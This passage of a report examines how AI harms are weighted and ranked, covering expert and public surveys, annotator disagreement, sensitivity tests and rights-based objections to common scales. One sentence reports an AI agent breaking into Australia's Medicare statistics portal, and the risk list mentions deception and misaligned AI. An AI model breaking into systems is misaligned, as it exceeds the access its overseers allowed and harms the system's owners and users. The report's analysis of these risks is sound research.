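| Hiring program, a person reviews each rejection | 1,000,000 | 0 | 3,000 | 0 |

If a missed tumour counts as much as 50 wrongful rejections, and a leaked record as much as a tenth of a wrongful rejection, the tumour tool does 5,200 units of harm a year under present rules and the hiring program does 5,000. The totals are close, but the tumour tool is about five times as harmful per person assessed. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors needs the totals, while a patient choosing a clinic needs the rate. Existing AI studies supply both kinds of figure. For example, the doctors' benchmark of medical advice gives severe errors per case, while the survey of 272 experts asked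 about harm to the world over five years, so adding such figures together would repeat the mistake made with tobacco and GHB.

The tumour tool ranks as the more harmful system, yet banning it would raise the harm from 5,200 to 8,050, because doctors working alone would miss more tumours. Reviewing the hiring program's rejections would cut its harm to 3,000, before counting the reviewers' wages. The ranking is also sensitive to the weights, since it reverses if a missed tumour counts as fewer than 48 rejections. The case against the ban is much less sensitive to them. The ban would cause 60 more missed tumours and prevent 1,500 records from leaking, so it does net harm as long as one missed tumour is worse than 25 leaked records. People who disagree widely about severity could still agree not to ban the tool.

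Separate rows for separate policies also help prevent a low score from being misread. A chatbot may cause little harm because its developer blocks dangerous requests. Officials who took its record as proof that the blocks were unnecessary would make the same mistake as someone who calls a drug safe because few people use it under a ban. A second row estimating the harm without the blocks would show the difference, although the estimate would be much less certain than the record.

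Comparing policies with a table still requires weights unless one policy is better in every column. Someone must decide, for example, how many leaked records are as bad as one missed tumour. Caulkins and colleagues want policymakers to make that judgement. Officials who work from the table alone can make it without disclosing their weights, so they should publish the weights beside the table.

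## What have surveys of experts and the public found?

No large survey seems to have asked people directly for AI severity weights, for example how many leaked records are as bad as one missed diagnosis, so it is hard to say how many people would disagree with the weights officials publish. Researchers have asked easier questions instead. Experts have forecast how much harm various AI risks will do, members of the public have said how risky AI seems, and annotators have rated the harmfulness of single prompts and images. The answers vary a great deal, but differences in values explain only part of the variation.

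### How the 272 experts answered

The survey by Saeri and colleagues covers the widest range of AI risks, with 24 drawn from a review of 74 earlier frameworks. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, each with at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. This Delphi study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw the ratings, one another's comments and AI-written summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

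The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over the severity levels, once for each of two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organisations and governments would add no new AI-specific safeguards, while in the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

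The researchers turned the points into a "mean severity" between 1 and 5. Despite its name, this figure measures risk, because it combines severity with likelihood. An expert who thinks a harm probably won't happen puts most of the points on "negligible", which lowers the mean however terrible the harm would be. A mean of 3 could describe a risk that is certain to do substantial harm, or one that is equally likely to do almost none and to be catastrophic. The results are therefore forecasts and cannot serve as severity weights.

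### The highest-rated risks

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
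| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are skills such as deception, hacking and weapons design, and the risk includes harm from misuse, accidents or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems. The order of these five risks means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth and the intervals overlap.

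Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall probability, because catastrophes are probably correlated and they did not ask the experts for a combined probability. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent likely. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would plausibly count as both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

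In the scenario with mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points. Five risks still had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe: 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11 per cent for power centralisation and for inequality with unemployment. No risk had less than a 5 per cent chance. Some experts thought power centralisation would persist because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it, and no technical safeguard changes that.

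The experts also rated who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and put most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged information, finance and national security the most exposed of 14 economic sectors.

### How far to trust the percentages

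The panel may have been unusually worried about AI. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 took part. The other participants nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more concerned than those who ignore it. Each expert also rated their own specialism, where concern may be highest. About 79 per cent of those who gave a region came from Europe or North America, and only two people came from Africa.

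Specialists are not necessarily good forecasters. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions did. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. But one of those tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths, compared with 1 million in the experts' rubric. This difference must explain some of the gap between the tournament estimates and the experts' estimates, though nobody knows how much.

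The researchers also report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. This is a loose test, since estimates of 2.5 and 20 per cent would count as agreeing. The question they cite, from the platform Metaculus, is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, so its threshold is much lower than theirs for deaths and higher for money.

The financial threshold makes the percentages especially easy to misread. Some experts argued that cyberattacks and scams involving AI already cost enough each year to pass $100 billion over the survey's five years. Another calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the harm would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole was flourishing. The 21 per cent chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks therefore covers both a million deaths and $100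 billion in losses, and the published figures don't separate the two.

The results for mitigations are even vaguer. The researchers deliberately kept the scenario short and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. One expert objected to the word "cost-effective", saying that the nuclear industry does not cut costs on safety. Another noticed that their estimate had moved by about five percentage points and wondered whether people just subtract a round number. The largest reductions were for risks that started high, such as competitive dynamics. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce or that work on them has already begun, or the estimates may just have had further to fall, but the survey data cannot show which explanation is right.

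The risks ranked differently when all 272 experts were asked to pick, from the full list of 24, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, about twice the 12.5 per cent that random choices would produce. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots and misplaced trust in a medical emergency, came 8th on this question but 20th by mean severity. Only the 111 experts who knew the subject had rated its severity, so vivid news stories may have influenced the other experts' choices. Another possible explanation is that the rubric leaves out something the experts care about. One expert described the problem as a "gradual erosion of human agency", which is hard to express in deaths or dollars. If that is the explanation, the rubric's trade-offs differ from the experts' own.

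All of these answers predate 2026, when an AI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. An expert who wrote in 2025 that AI tools could not yet create their own goals might answer differently today. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the survey to track such changes, but no repeat seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. People can reach this policy view because they think a catastrophe is likely or because they think even a small chance of one is unacceptable.

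### Where the experts disagreed most

For most risks, the typical expert's expected harm was close to "substantial". Experts disagreed most about how many points to put on "catastrophic". This disagreement was larger for risks such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical record to start from, than for risks such as cybercrime, which have one.

Saeri and colleagues consider disagreement about vulnerability largely empirical, since better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to a risk. They consider disagreement about responsibility largely normative. For example, no further data would settle whether suppliers of computing power should answer for harm that arises when many AI agents interact. One expert gave regulators little responsibility for AI-assisted fraud, arguing that judges are not responsible for the crimes they try. Saeri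 and colleagues do not classify disagreement about severity in this way.

Experts probably disagree about the chance of catastrophe more because of facts than because of values. The rubric had already set how many deaths were equivalent to a given financial loss, so experts had little room to apply their own weights. They had more room where an anchor has no number, as with "societal breakdown", and where a risk could cause several kinds of harm. The survey is therefore much better evidence of what experts expect than of how they would trade one harm against another.

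### Experts and the public

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, and 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 statements drawn at random from the same set of 71 about what AI might do within ten years, such as "AI creates many jobs". The public's average risk rating was 34.7 per cent and the experts' was 19.3 per cent.

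These percentages are positions on a scale from −100 to +100, not shares of people. Participants answered on a six-point scale, where the two averages are about 4.4 and 4.0. The gap is real but less than half a point. On average, the experts also thought the developments were more likely and more useful.

The average hides large differences between topics.

| In ten years, AI... | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
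|---|---|---|
| drives cars independently | −11.1 | 36.1 |
| decides on medical treatments | 12.8 | 45.9 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 4.9 | 20.9 |
| administers justice | 39.5 | 64.6 |
| decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| destroys many jobs | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| knows everything about me | 74.4 | 60.8 |
| favours certain groups of people | 62.3 | 38.2 |

The experts were much less worried than the public about self-driving cars, but more worried about AI that favours certain groups. If the list had contained more statements about bias and surveillance and fewer about machines replacing doctors and drivers, the overall gap between experts and the public would have been smaller or might have reversed. Small differences in the table are unreliable because only about 25 experts rated each statement, which gives their averages a margin of error of roughly 25 points.

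Both the public and the experts rated AI in hiring as far riskier than AI in diagnosis, although most people would presumably rather lose a job opportunity than have a doctor miss a tumour. These views are compatible because participants rated how risky each development was for them personally, not how bad a single error would be. They may think a diagnostic tool makes few serious mistakes, or be reassured by its benefits. People who saw AI as more useful tended to see it as less risky, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Ratings like these partly measure general approval of a technology, so they are a poor source of severity weights.

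Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to people's overall opinion of AI. Benefits counted about 3.2 times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public, which suggests that experts discount risk more heavily. But when the researchers compared average ratings of the 71 topics instead of individual people, risk counted almost equally in the two groups (coefficients of −0.48 and −0.50), and experts differed mainly in giving benefits slightly more weight.

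Expertise may not explain the whole gap between the experts and the public. The experts had a median age of 36.5 and were 78 per cent male, while the public sample had a median age of 51 and was 48 per cent male. The experts also answered in English and the public in German. A fairer comparison would match the two groups on age and gender.

Polls about only the worst outcome provide even less information about severity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a US poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Their answers mainly show how likely they think that outcome is, not how they would compare it with mass unemployment or the loss of privacy.

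### Country, age, gender and ethnicity

Annotators, who rate prompts and AI outputs so that developers can train and test their systems, provide more direct evidence on severity. They all judge the same text or image, so they have less room to disagree about the facts than forecasters do.

Women often rate AI harms higher than men do. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful on average, both to themselves and to others, and non-White annotators also gave higher scores. The gender difference hardly changed when the researchers removed 350 sexual or gender-related images, which they had suspected might explain it. In *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), women were more concerned than men about many of the harms that could follow when education systems use data on personality or emotions, and none of the harms concerned men more.

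Differences between ethnic groups can be statistically clear but small. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), another study of AI-generated images, Black raters gave higher harm scores than White raters with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When raters were asked how harmful other people would find the image, the probability fell to 0.53. Age differences were weak.

The evidence on geography is harder to interpret. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) models severity ratings using raters' ethnicity, age and gender and two measures of regional values. Ratings fell by 0.26 points for each one-unit increase in one of these measures, which seems to contrast an emphasis on survival with an emphasis on self-expression. Raters aged 18 to 24 gave ratings 0.30 points lower than the comparison age group did. Women's ratings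 were 0.08 points higher than men's, a difference within the margin of error. The model lets the effects of age, gender and ethnicity vary with regional values, so none of these figures applies everywhere.

The effect of a personal characteristic can also depend on the type of harm. In *PluriHarms* (2026), the effect of harm to children on ratings varied with the annotator's ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation. Psychological harm apparently had less effect on older annotators' ratings. These interactions were small, though, and annotators' characteristics and the content of the prompts together explained only about 31 per cent of the variation in ratings. Two people of the same age, gender and ethnicity can still disagree widely, so a panel with one member from each group would not represent the full range of opinion.

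Small differences in how groups rate risks can change a close ranking. The panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed included 184 men and 71 women. If the women rated one risk 0.3 points higher than the men did, its average would be about 0.07 points lower than on a panel with equal numbers of men and women. That difference is larger than the gap between the first and fifth risks in the survey's ranking. If women rated every risk higher by the same amount, the order would stay the same, so a panel's composition matters most when groups differ about some harms and not others.

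### What an average hides

People who rate the same harm differently may disagree about facts, definitions, how to use the scale, or values. Averaging their ratings combines all four kinds of disagreement, and what the average hides depends on the kind.

Factual disagreement is clearest in the experts' comments on misaligned AI. One expected that by 2030 AI models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and considered a catastrophe quite likely without new safeguards. Others doubted that AI systems could have goals at all. An average doesn't show whether experts are divided in this way. The mean is 21.5 per cent if all 120 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5 per cent, and also if 24 of them say 90 per cent and the other 96 say about 4 per cent. In the second case, a regulator should find out what the 24 know or believe that the others don't.

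Readers can also mistake an average probability for a share of people. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported the 21.5 per cent in a headline as one in five scientists thinking AI could develop dangerous capabilities. The project's own website, MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, labels its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although the experts did not choose a single level.

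When raters use different definitions, they answer different questions. One expert gave the example of a formula that estimates a patient's kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, so those patients are less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all of these deaths or only those beyond what would happen without the formula, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover. If half a panel counts total harm and the other half counts only extra harm, the average measures neither. In a comment on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a post by one of the study's co-authors, a reader similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI.

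Experts also differed over whether the cause of a harm should count as a harm itself. One rated lack of transparency low because its consequences belong under other risks, while another blamed it for deaths in health care and aviation. Competitive dynamics may have ranked high partly because some experts counted every disaster that a race between companies could cause.

The German survey suggests that people use rating scales differently. Participants rated how positive or negative each development would be if it came true. The public gave "AI destroys humanity" an average of −43.4, while the experts gave it −80.8. On the original six-point scale, where 1 is the most negative answer, these are about 2.4 and 1.5. The gap is probably due to some participants avoiding extreme answers, not taking the scenario seriously or answering carelessly, since it seems unlikely that the public minds extinction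 less than AI researchers do. Brauner and colleagues attribute the experts' wider range of ratings to more nuanced views, but these differences in how people answer could also produce it.

Averaging severity scores gives more influence to people who use more of the scale. Suppose one rater scores a leaked record 2 and a wrongful rejection 3, while another scores them 5 and 1. The averages are 3.5 and 2, which match the second rater's ranking only because that person's scores are further apart.

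Values are the hardest of the four to isolate. In the German survey, experts and the public saw nearly the same risk in AI destroying many jobs, but the experts rated that outcome close to neutral overall (2.9), while the public rated it clearly negative (−33.5). The gap suggests a difference in values, but part of it may be factual, because the experts were also much more likely to expect AI to create many jobs. The link between regional values and severity ratings is better evidence that values matter, because those raters were judging the same material.

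Averaging makes sense for estimates of fact, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but it is harder to justify for values. If one person minds a loss of privacy more than another does, the difference is not an error that averaging can correct, and the survey's average depends on how many people with each view the researchers recruited. Researchers who publish an average severity rating should therefore also publish the spread of answers and the results for each group.

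## Do rankings survive a change of weights?

Disagreement about severity matters to a regulator or funder only if it changes which harm comes first. An analyst can check this with a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing a ranking's inputs, here mainly the weights, to see whether the order changes. Some versions of this test are much weaker than others, and a weak one can make an unstable ranking look stable.

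### Four tests on one example

The table below gives invented scores for three AI products on three kinds of harm, where 100 is the worst outcome on each scale. The weights are 0.5 for health, 0.3 for livelihood and 0.2 for privacy.

| Product | Health | Livelihood | Privacy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic chatbot | 80 | 20 | 50 | 56 |
| Benefits model | 30 | 80 | 50 | 49 |
| Tutoring app | 20 | 10 | 45 | 22 |

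The simplest test is to change one weight at a time and rescale the others so that they still add up to 1. The chatbot stays first if the weight on health is lowered to 0.43, or if the weight on livelihood is raised to 0.37. But taking 0.07 from health and giving all of it to livelihood puts the benefits model first, by 52.5 to 51.8. People who care less about health than the panel did may well care more about livelihood, so a test that adjusts one weight at a time can miss the most likely disagreement and make the ranking look more stable than it is.

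Calculating the break-even weight, at which two items swap places, is more informative. The chatbot and the benefits model score the same on privacy, so only the other two weights matter. The chatbot is 50 points worse on health and the benefits model is 60 points worse on livelihood, so the chatbot ranks as more harmful as long as health has more than 60/50, or 1.2, times the weight of livelihood. The panel's ratio was about 1.7, but its members only have to defend the claim that the right ratio is above 1.2. The same kind of calculation showed that alcohol stayed at the top of the UK drug ranking until the weight on harm to users was raised to about 69 per cent of the total.

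With many items and criteria, there are too many break-even points to read. Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis draws thousands of random sets of weights and counts how often each item comes first. If every set of weights is equally likely, the benefits model comes first about 55 per cent of the time, the chatbot 45 per cent and the tutoring app never. The panel's ranking therefore depends on its view that health deserves more weight. The analyst can restrict the draw to weights that people find acceptable. If everyone agrees that health should count at least as much as livelihood, the chatbot comes first about 91 per cent of the time. These percentages are shares of the sets of weights drawn, not probabilities that the chatbot is worse.

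The order of two items is most secure under dominance, when one scores higher than the other on every criterion. The tutoring app scores lower than both other products on all three harms, so it comes last whatever the weights. Real rankings also contain such pairs. In Stelling and colleagues' evaluation of safety policies, OpenAI scored higher than Meta on all four dimensions, so no reweighting could put Meta ahead. The order of OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, depends on how much weight governance gets.

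### Re-scoring the expert survey

In the Delphi survey of 272 experts, the scores given to the severity levels act as weights. Scoring the levels from 1 to 5 counts a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, as only five times as bad as negligible harm. *Severity × Likelihood*, MIT FutureTech's chart of the results, gives the example of a risk with a 20 per cent chance of negligible harm, 30 per cent of minor, 30 per cent of substantial, 15 per cent of severe and 5 per cent of catastrophic. Its mean severity is 2.55, of which the chance of catastrophe contributes 0.25, or about a tenth. If the levels are instead scored 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the mean is 683, and the same 5 per cent chance contributes 500, or nearly three-quarters.

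The chance of catastrophe is also a weighted score, with a weight of 1 on the top severity level and 0 on the others. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses this measure for its first finding but the mean for its list of the most severe risks. By default, MIT's interactive chart sorts the risks by the chance of catastrophe. The mean puts the top five in a different order.

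| Risk | Rank by mean severity | Rank by chance of catastrophe | Total with tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 1st (3.49) | 1st (21.5%) | 2,283 to 2,694 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Joint 1st (3.49) | 2nd (21.0%) | 2,242 to 2,650 |
| Power centralisation | 4th (3.47) | 3rd (18.0%) | 1,981 to 2,384 |
| Competitive dynamics | Joint 1st (3.49) | 4th (16.6%) | 1,886 to 2,269 |
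| False information | 5th (3.44) | 5th (12.8%) | 1,533 to 1,923 |

The last column gives ranges because a mean and a chance of catastrophe do not determine how the remaining probability is spread over the four lower levels. The low figure comes from putting all of it on "substantial" and "severe", and the high figure from splitting it between "negligible" and "severe". Both extremes are unrealistic, and exact totals require the full distributions, which are in the study's open data. Even at the high end, the catastrophic level accounts for about two-thirds or more of every total, so tenfold steps rank the risks in the same order as the chance of catastrophe does, unless the experts spread the rest of their points very differently from one risk to another. The exception is the top two risks, which are too close to separate.

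Much smaller steps would also change the order. If "catastrophic" scores about 6.4 instead of 5 and the other levels keep their scores, power centralisation overtakes competitive dynamics. Anyone who thinks a catastrophic harm is twice as bad as a severe one would score it 8, which is above that threshold.

Dominance can't rank the top two risks, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. They have the same mean, but dangerous capabilities has the higher chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics must therefore have a higher chance of reaching at least one lower level, or its mean would be lower. Neither risk is worse at every level, so ranking them requires a judgement about how much worse each level is than the one below.

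False information ranks lower still when all 24 risks are included. Figures that Saeri and colleagues give elsewhere imply that the chance of catastrophe is about 17 per cent for misaligned AI and 14 per cent for governance failure, both above the 12.8 per cent for false information. That puts false information seventh at best on this measure. Yet the study's executive summary lists it among four "highest-severity risks" and leaves out competitive dynamics, which scores higher on both measures.

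The chart from MIT FutureTech could also mislead a reader who worries mainly about rare disasters. It plots mean severity against the chance of substantial or worse harm, and describes risks in the upper right as needing immediate attention. A risk with a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 90 per cent chance of negligible harm has a mean of 1.4 and a 10 per cent chance of substantial or worse harm, which puts it near the bottom left. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm, and nothing worse, has a mean of 3 and a chance of 100 per cent. If each level of severity is weighted ten times as heavily as the one below it, the first risk has a mean of about 1,001 and the second 100, so the risk that looks less urgent on the chart is about ten times as large.

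### What the confidence intervals add

The 95 per cent intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap for all five risks, and every one of them includes 17 to 18 per cent. This is a reason for caution about the new order, but overlapping intervals do not prove that two risks are equal. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by 8.7 percentage points. If the two estimates were independent, the interval for that difference would be roughly 2 to 15 points, so the gap is probably real. The gap of 4.9 points between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics has an interval of about −2 to 12, so the order of those two could easily be an accident of who took part. (Some experts rated both risks, so these intervals are approximate.)

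The intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of experts. Ten times as many experts would make them much narrower, but would not help anyone decide how much worse a catastrophic harm is than a severe one. An analyst has to test uncertainty about the panel and the weights separately, or vary both together.

### Maximum, sum or mean

Even with fixed weights, the ranking can depend on the aggregation rule, which combines several harms into one score. The numbers in the next table are invented, and each is the severity of one harm after weighting.

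| System | Harms recorded | Maximum | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-cloning app | 90, 10, 10 | **90** | 110 | 37 |
| Tenant-screening tool | 50, 50, 40, 20 | 50 | **160** | 40 |
| Exam-marking program | 70 | 70 | 70 | **70** |

Each system comes first under one of the rules. The exam-marking program would come first by the sum only if the weight on its one harm more than doubled, assuming the other systems don't cause that harm. Switching from the sum to the mean also puts it first, without changing any weight.

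The mean is the hardest of the three to defend for combining harms, because it can make a system look less harmful when it does more damage. If the exam-marking program also caused a mild harm scored 6, its mean would fall from 70 to 38, and the tenant-screening tool would rank as more harmful. Including a zero for every kind of harm a system doesn't cause fixes this, but the mean then always ranks systems in the same order as the sum.

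The sum counts all the damage, but it can rise when one harm is recorded as two entries. The maximum avoids that problem and is suitable for deciding which cases deserve a closer look, but it ranks the tenant-screening tool last even though that tool has the largest total.

The expert survey used the maximum across types of harm, as MIT FutureTech instructed, and the mean across experts. Using the median across experts instead could change the ranking. If a fifth of the experts think a catastrophe very likely and the rest think it very unlikely, that minority has little effect on the median but largely determines the mean.

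### A ranking that uses only the order

*AI Harmonics* (2025) tries to avoid arbitrary severity numbers by using only the order of severities. Its main test uses 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies. Each annotation records the kind of harm and the group affected. The framework then needs an order of the nine groups, from least to most severe. In the test, artists and content creators come lowest, workers fifth, vulnerable groups seventh, government eighth and the general public highest. This order is only an illustration, and users can replace it.

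The framework adapts the Gini index, best known as a measure of income inequality. To calculate a Gini index, an analyst lines people up from poorest to richest and plots the share of total income that each successive part of the line has earned. A similar curve for harm would need numerical severities to add up. *AI Harmonics* lines up the annotations in one category of harm, from the lowest-ranked group to the highest, and plots the rank itself, divided by the number of ranks. The area under this curve is the category's score, called AIH. Working out the area gives a simple formula:

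AIH = (average rank − 0.5) ÷ number of ranks

Political and economic harms scored highest, at 0.85, which means the average rank of the affected groups was about 8.2 out of 9. Physical and psychological harms both scored 0.73, and financial and business harms scored lowest, at 0.51.

With this method, nobody can change the result by giving the top group a 10 instead of a 9. The code and data are public, so a critic can enter a different order and recalculate the scores.

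But averaging ranks brings back the assumption that every step between ranks is the same size. Suppose half the incidents in one category affect the lowest-ranked group and half affect the highest, while all the incidents in a second category affect the sixth group. The average ranks are 5 and 6, so the second category scores higher. If severity instead doubled at each step, from 1 up to 256, the order of the groups would be the same, but the averages would be 128.5 and 32, making the first category about four times as bad. Applying AIH to the five severity levels in the expert survey would also treat the steps as equal, so it would leave the ranking by mean severity unchanged.

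The score is also a poor measure of concentration, although *AI Harmonics* describes it as one. A category whose incidents all affected the general public would score 0.94, and one whose incidents all affected artists would score 0.06, even though harm in both is equally concentrated on a single group.

The largest remaining judgement is the order of the groups. Because the order ranks who suffers rather than how badly, the illustrative order counts an accident that kills a worker for less than an inconvenience to the general public. *AI Harmonics* calculates how far each category's score could move under any possible order. Political and economic harms could score from 0.13 to 0.86, and the illustrative order puts them near the top of that range. Financial and business harms could score from 0.35 to 0.67. Reversing the order would change each score to 1 minus its current value, which would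 put political and economic harms last, at 0.15, and financial and business harms first, at 0.49.

The framework's other tests are milder. One makes one, two or five random swaps between neighbouring groups in the order. The resulting rankings of harms correlate at 0.97 or more with one another, which *AI Harmonics* presents as evidence of robustness. Small disagreements about the order therefore change the rankings little. But completely reversing the order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, and people who disagree about whether harm to artists or to the general public is worse are disagreeing about groups that are not next to each other in the order. Another test deletes up to 80 per cent of the annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories stay the same. This helps show how much data the method needs, but it does not show whether the order of the groups is right.

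### How often analysts test their weights

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives advice on indices that combine many measures, such as rankings of countries. It treats sensitivity analysis as a standard step in building an index. It recommends testing the weights as well as other choices, such as which indicators to include, how to put them on a common scale and how to aggregate them. An analyst who varies these choices together can report a range of ranks for each item. Among the five risks in the table above, competitive dynamics would rank "first to fourth", which is closer to what the experts' answers support than "joint first".

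Tests of whether different weights would change the order appear to be uncommon in AI risk rankings, though no survey seems to have counted them. Saeri and colleagues report confidence intervals but do not test other numbers for the severity levels. The CORTEX simulations kept the weights fixed. Wu and colleagues varied theirs, but only in order to find a set that gave a stable ranking. They did not test whether their ranking of medical AI systems would hold under a doctor's or a patient's own weights.

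## Can harms to rights, dignity and mental health share a scale with deaths and losses?

Testing a ranking under different weights makes sense only if some set of weights could be right. Some philosophers and human rights lawyers doubt that any number can express how a harm to someone's dignity compares with a financial loss. If they are correct, no choice of weights can fix the ranking, because the two harms can't be measured on a common scale.

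### Neither worse nor equal

Two harms are incommensurable if neither is worse and they are not equally bad. Joseph Raz describes a test for this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Suppose a face recognition error puts an innocent man in a cell overnight, and a voice-cloning scam costs a pensioner $20,000. Many people would hesitate to call either harm worse. If the two were equally bad, raising the loss to $20,100 would make the scam the worse harm, yet most of these people would probably still hesitate. Severity weights can't reproduce this pattern, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

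The test doesn't rule out all comparisons. Ruth Chang, who argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such items can be "on a par", notes that people stop hesitating when the difference is large enough. A night in a cell is clearly worse than losing $5 and clearly less bad than losing a home. An analyst can often use a range of exchange rates, even though people may not have a single one.

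Suppose people agree only that a wrongful arrest is as bad as 20 to 200 wrongful job rejections. A policy that prevents 10 arrests and causes 100 rejections is worth adopting at every rate in that range, because it breaks even at 10 rejections per arrest. If it causes 1,000 rejections, it breaks even at 100, and the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it. Those who doubt that harms can be incommensurable say that people who hesitate over such comparisons are unsure of their own values. Whether they are right matters less to a regulator than to a philosopher, because the regulator can justify only a range of weights either way.

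### Rights as limits on totals

The objection from rights applies even where people can compare two harms. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps that individuals hold against collective goals. Suppose a benefits agency could save $50 million with a model that falsely accuses 200 immigrant families of fraud. If savings and accusations share a scale, a large enough saving will always justify the accusations. Someone who thinks the families have a right not to be discriminated against would reject that conclusion.

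In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling raise a practical objection to cost-benefit analysis, which converts a policy's effects into money and compares the totals. Analysts count what they can price, they argue, so harms without a price tend to be left out. Gomez and colleagues concede that severity thresholds have a similar bias, since they accommodate casualties and property damage more easily than harms that are diffuse or fall mainly on marginalised groups.

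However, a right against discrimination mainly tells the agency what it must not do. It is less help to a regulator with one team of inspectors who must choose whether to inspect a discriminatory benefits model or a faulty tumour tool. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as "side constraints" on what anyone may do and trying to minimise total violations, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights". A common scale is much easier to defend for deciding where to send inspectors than for deciding whether the agency may discriminate.

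### What budgets and courts reveal

Economists reply that anyone who divides a budget already weighs harms against each other, and that hidden trade-offs are often bad. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 measures for preventing deaths in the US. They calculated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year. Heinzerling and Ackerman later objected that many of the measures had never taken effect, so there was less money to move.

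Even taken at face value, the study compares only deaths with deaths. It is a good argument for consistency within one kind of harm, but it doesn't show how many discriminatory decisions are as bad as a death. A single budget decision doesn't show that either, because an agency that prevents 100 discriminatory rejections instead of one death may be following a legal duty or reacting to a newspaper campaign. The economists' better point is that a published rate can be corrected. If the agency publishes the rate of 100 to one, the families of people who died can challenge it, whereas they may never learn of an unstated preference.

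Courts already attach money to violations of rights. The European Court of Human Rights can award victims damages for non-financial harm such as distress. *Measuring Violations of Human Rights* (Altwicker-Hámori, Altwicker and Peters, 2016) analysed 929 cases and found that awards varied with the intensity of the violation, and also with which state was responsible and whether the applicant was a person or an organisation. According to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law, this work made it possible to derive a "hierarchy" of rights, and a continuing project examines how awards change when a case involves several violations. The results may show whether judges add such harms together.

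Court awards would still make poor severity weights. They can vary with the state responsible, but torture is equally bad for the victim whichever state commits it. And when a court awards €10,000 for an unlawful detention, it does not permit governments to detain more people unlawfully as long as they pay the same amount.

### Scale, scope and remedy

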